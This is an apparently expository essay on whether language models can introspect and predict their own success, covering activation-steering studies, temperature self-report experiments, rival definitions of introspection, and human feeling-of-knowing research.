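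A probe's forecast may reflect the experimenter's knowledge rather than the model's, so it matters whether the model itself uses the signal that the probe reads. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, researchers shifted Gemma's activations in a direction they associated with high confidence, and it declined to answer fewer questions. Shifting them the opposite way made it decline more. This suggests that Gemma uses its confidence. However, the researchers found the direction by comparing cases where Gemma strongly preferred its best answer over declining with cases where that preference was weak, so the direction may partly represent a preference for answering.

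### What counts as introspection

Researchers also disagree about what counts as introspection in a model. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) require only that a report accurately describe an internal state and that the state help to cause the report. Their example is *temperature*, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. Users set it, and the model can't read it directly. They asked Google's Gemini to write a short sentence about elephants and then judge whether its temperature was high or low. At a low setting, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals, remarked on how plain this was and answered "LOW". At a high setting, it wrote about stampeding hordes and "quivering scents" and answered "HIGH". Comșa and Shanahan count this as introspection because the temperature affected the sentence,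 which in turn affected the judgement.

"Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?" doesn't count Gemini's account of how it wrote a poem as introspection. Gemini said it had read the poem aloud several times, which it couldn't have done, and it was most likely imitating what human writers say about their work.

Comșa and Shanahan's definition of introspection doesn't require privileged access, because philosophers and psychologists dispute whether even people have it. On some theories, people work out their own mental states much as they work out other people's. If those theories are right, requiring privileged access could exclude human introspection too.

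*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* argues that a correct self-report isn't always introspection, even when the reported state caused it. In its example, an experimenter takes a sleeping man's temperature and shows him the reading when he wakes up. The man correctly reports a fever, but he hasn't introspected, because anyone could have read the thermometer. The paper therefore requires introspection to use a process more reliable than any available to a third party who has no special knowledge of the situation and uses the same amount of computation or less. It also argues that asking the model has no practical benefit if an outside evaluator could have produced the same report.

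The researchers repeated the temperature test with four GPT and Gemini models, and asked for factual or "crazy" sentences as well as ordinary ones. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting, which is good evidence that they relied on style. Other models that saw the same request and sentence judged the temperature equally well. This is weaker evidence against privileged access, because none of the judgements beat the random baseline. The sentences may have contained too little information for any model to infer the temperature. The reports were also too inaccurate to satisfy the lighter definition.

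The limit on computation helps to settle how strong the reference forecaster should be, since it excludes an outsider who simulates the model using a great deal of computation. It doesn't settle whether training the outsider on the model's record counts toward the limit. It also makes introspection depend on what other people can do. If someone invented a way to read a model's confidence from its activations with little computation, the model would no longer count as introspecting under this definition, even though it hadn't changed.

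The lighter definition avoids that problem but is too easy to satisfy to be a useful test. A model that read its own exam results and concluded it was weak on sport would pass, because its gaps in knowledge caused the results. The two definitions are more compatible if we treat the causal link as what we want to find and the comparison with outsiders as one way to find it. A model that beats comparable outsiders probably has a source of information they lack, but a model that ties with them may still have one.

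Singh and colleagues think even privileged access is not enough for self-knowledge. A program could print "my activations were altered" whenever some internal number passed a threshold. It would often be right, and no one who saw only the input could match it, but it wouldn't represent its own states as states. Singh and colleagues require a system to form representations of its other representations, and they don't think accurate reports alone can prove that it does.

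A researcher at Anthropic inserted a concept into Claude models' activations, and the models sometimes reported the interference. Singh and colleagues tried this on four open models and added trials in which only the prompt pushed the model towards a concept. The models often reported interference there too, which suggests that they detected something unusual without knowing its source. Predicting its own success requires less of a model. If a simple internal signal indicates which answers it will get right, the model can know what it knows without a theory of its own mind.

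### How people do on the same test

Psychologists have made a similar comparison with people. Someone who can't recall the capital of Chile may still feel she would recognize it. Koriat (1993) cites many studies in which such a *feeling of knowing* predicted later memory better than chance.

Nelson, Leonesio and colleagues (1986), in *A Comparison of Three Predictors of an Individual's Memory Performance*, tested whether a person's own judgment of what they know predicts their memory performance better than information from other people does. They asked 168 students general-knowledge questions until each had missed at least 12. The students ranked the questions they had missed by how likely they thought they were to recognize the answers, then took a memory test, which for most of them was multiple choice. The researchers compared each student's ranking with two rankings of the same questions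 based on other people.

| Ranking | Correlation with the student's results | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| How many other people had recalled the answer | 0.38 | 69% |
| The student's own feeling of knowing | 0.28 | 64% |
| Other people's average feeling of knowing | 0.12 | 56% |

(The last column counts only pairs that the ranking could separate. It follows from the correlation and is closely related to AUROC.)

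The difficulty of the questions predicted the students' results better than their own feelings did. When the students compared two questions again, they gave the same verdict 83% of the time, so erratic judgement doesn't explain this. Nelson and colleagues suggest that people may pay too little attention to how hard a question is for people in general.

The students' feelings did add information, though. Among questions of similar difficulty, feelings had a correlation of 0.34 with results on the multiple-choice tests, while the small remaining differences in difficulty had a correlation of only 0.08. Difficulty also added information beyond the feelings. Among questions that a student had ranked equally, its correlation with results was 0.28.

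Item difficulty is a stronger reference than our argument requires, because it comes from other people's graded answers to the same questions, which an input-only forecaster doesn't see. The ranking from other people's feelings is more like Moran and Whiting's pooled confidence. Pooled confidence usually beat a model's own, but the students' own feelings did better than other people's. The comparison isn't exact, because the students judged only questions they had already tried and failed to answer.

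In *The Feeling of Another Person's Knowing* (Jameson, Nelson and colleagues, 1993), an observer watched each of 106 people try to recall answers, then predicted which of the missed answers the person would recognize. A judge made the same predictions with almost no information about the person. The people themselves predicted best, followed by the observers and then the judges. The observers' predictions were related to visible clues, such as how long a person took to give up and how plausible their wrong answers were. A reference forecaster that reads a model's reasoning is in a similar position to these observers.

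Requiring people to add information to an outside forecast is a more sensible test of whether they know what they know than requiring them to beat every such forecast. Nelson and colleagues' students met the first requirement, so it isn't too strict. They would have failed the second, which would be a strange result for people who could tell which of two equally hard questions they would get right.

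Passing doesn't prove that the students had access to something no outsider could have. Nelson and colleagues point out that a student may draw on having taken a geography course, which a friend could also know. They count this as privileged access because other people might not happen to have the information. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* sets a stricter standard, and the experiment doesn't show whether the students would meet it.

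### When the source of confidence matters

On familiar tasks with a long record of results, the source of a model's confidence doesn't matter to a user if the confidence is useful. The user should choose whichever forecast, or combination of forecasts, scores best. Liu and colleagues give the example of a medical system that should refer a case to a doctor when the evidence conflicts. A doctor who receives the right cases has no reason to care whether the system detected its own ignorance or just recognized a hard case.

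The source of a model's confidence matters when a user has to choose between models. If two models' confidence reflects only how hard a question is for models in general, the user can use it to decide when to check an answer but not which model to ask. Moran and Whiting point out that systems that send each question to the most confident model depend on the assumption that its confidence reflects something about that model in particular.

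It also matters on new kinds of task, where an outsider's past data may mislead. Zhou and colleagues' fine-tuned forecaster, for example, was much weaker on unfamiliar benchmarks. A model that could detect its own gaps might keep its skill there, but existing signals don't reliably detect those gaps. On questions from Al Jazeera, a news source outside the training data, the ECE of Sarfati and colleagues' probe rose from 0.044 to 0.140, and the AUROC of the model's stated confidence fell to 0.587.

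A new model has no record, and an update can make an old record out of date. Suppose an update raises our model's success rate on sport from 40% to 80%. A topic reader using the old record still forecasts 40% for sport, so its overall Brier score is 0.24, whereas an up-to-date forecast would score 0.16. A self-prediction that tracked the change would be useful immediately, but its advantage might not last long, because 100 graded sport answers would be enough to estimate the new rate to within about four percentage points.

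Users also cannot assume that a model's self-predictions will reflect changes in its behaviour after an update. GPT-4o's predictions partly followed its changed behaviour, but Qwen2.5-72B's lagged behind. Developers could check this by changing a model without giving it any record of the results, then testing whether its forecasts change in the right direction. This would also help show where the forecasts come from.

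A record of a model's runs may never be long enough to show rare behaviour. If a model does something harmful once in 10,000 runs, an outsider needs about 30,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it. Atkinson and colleagues also mention claims about purely internal reasoning, which no record of behaviour can confirm. Self-reports would be most useful in these cases, but there are few or no outcomes to score them against. A user would have to rely on how accurate the model's reports were where outcomes were available, and on evidence from inside the model that the same process produced the reports that can't be scored.
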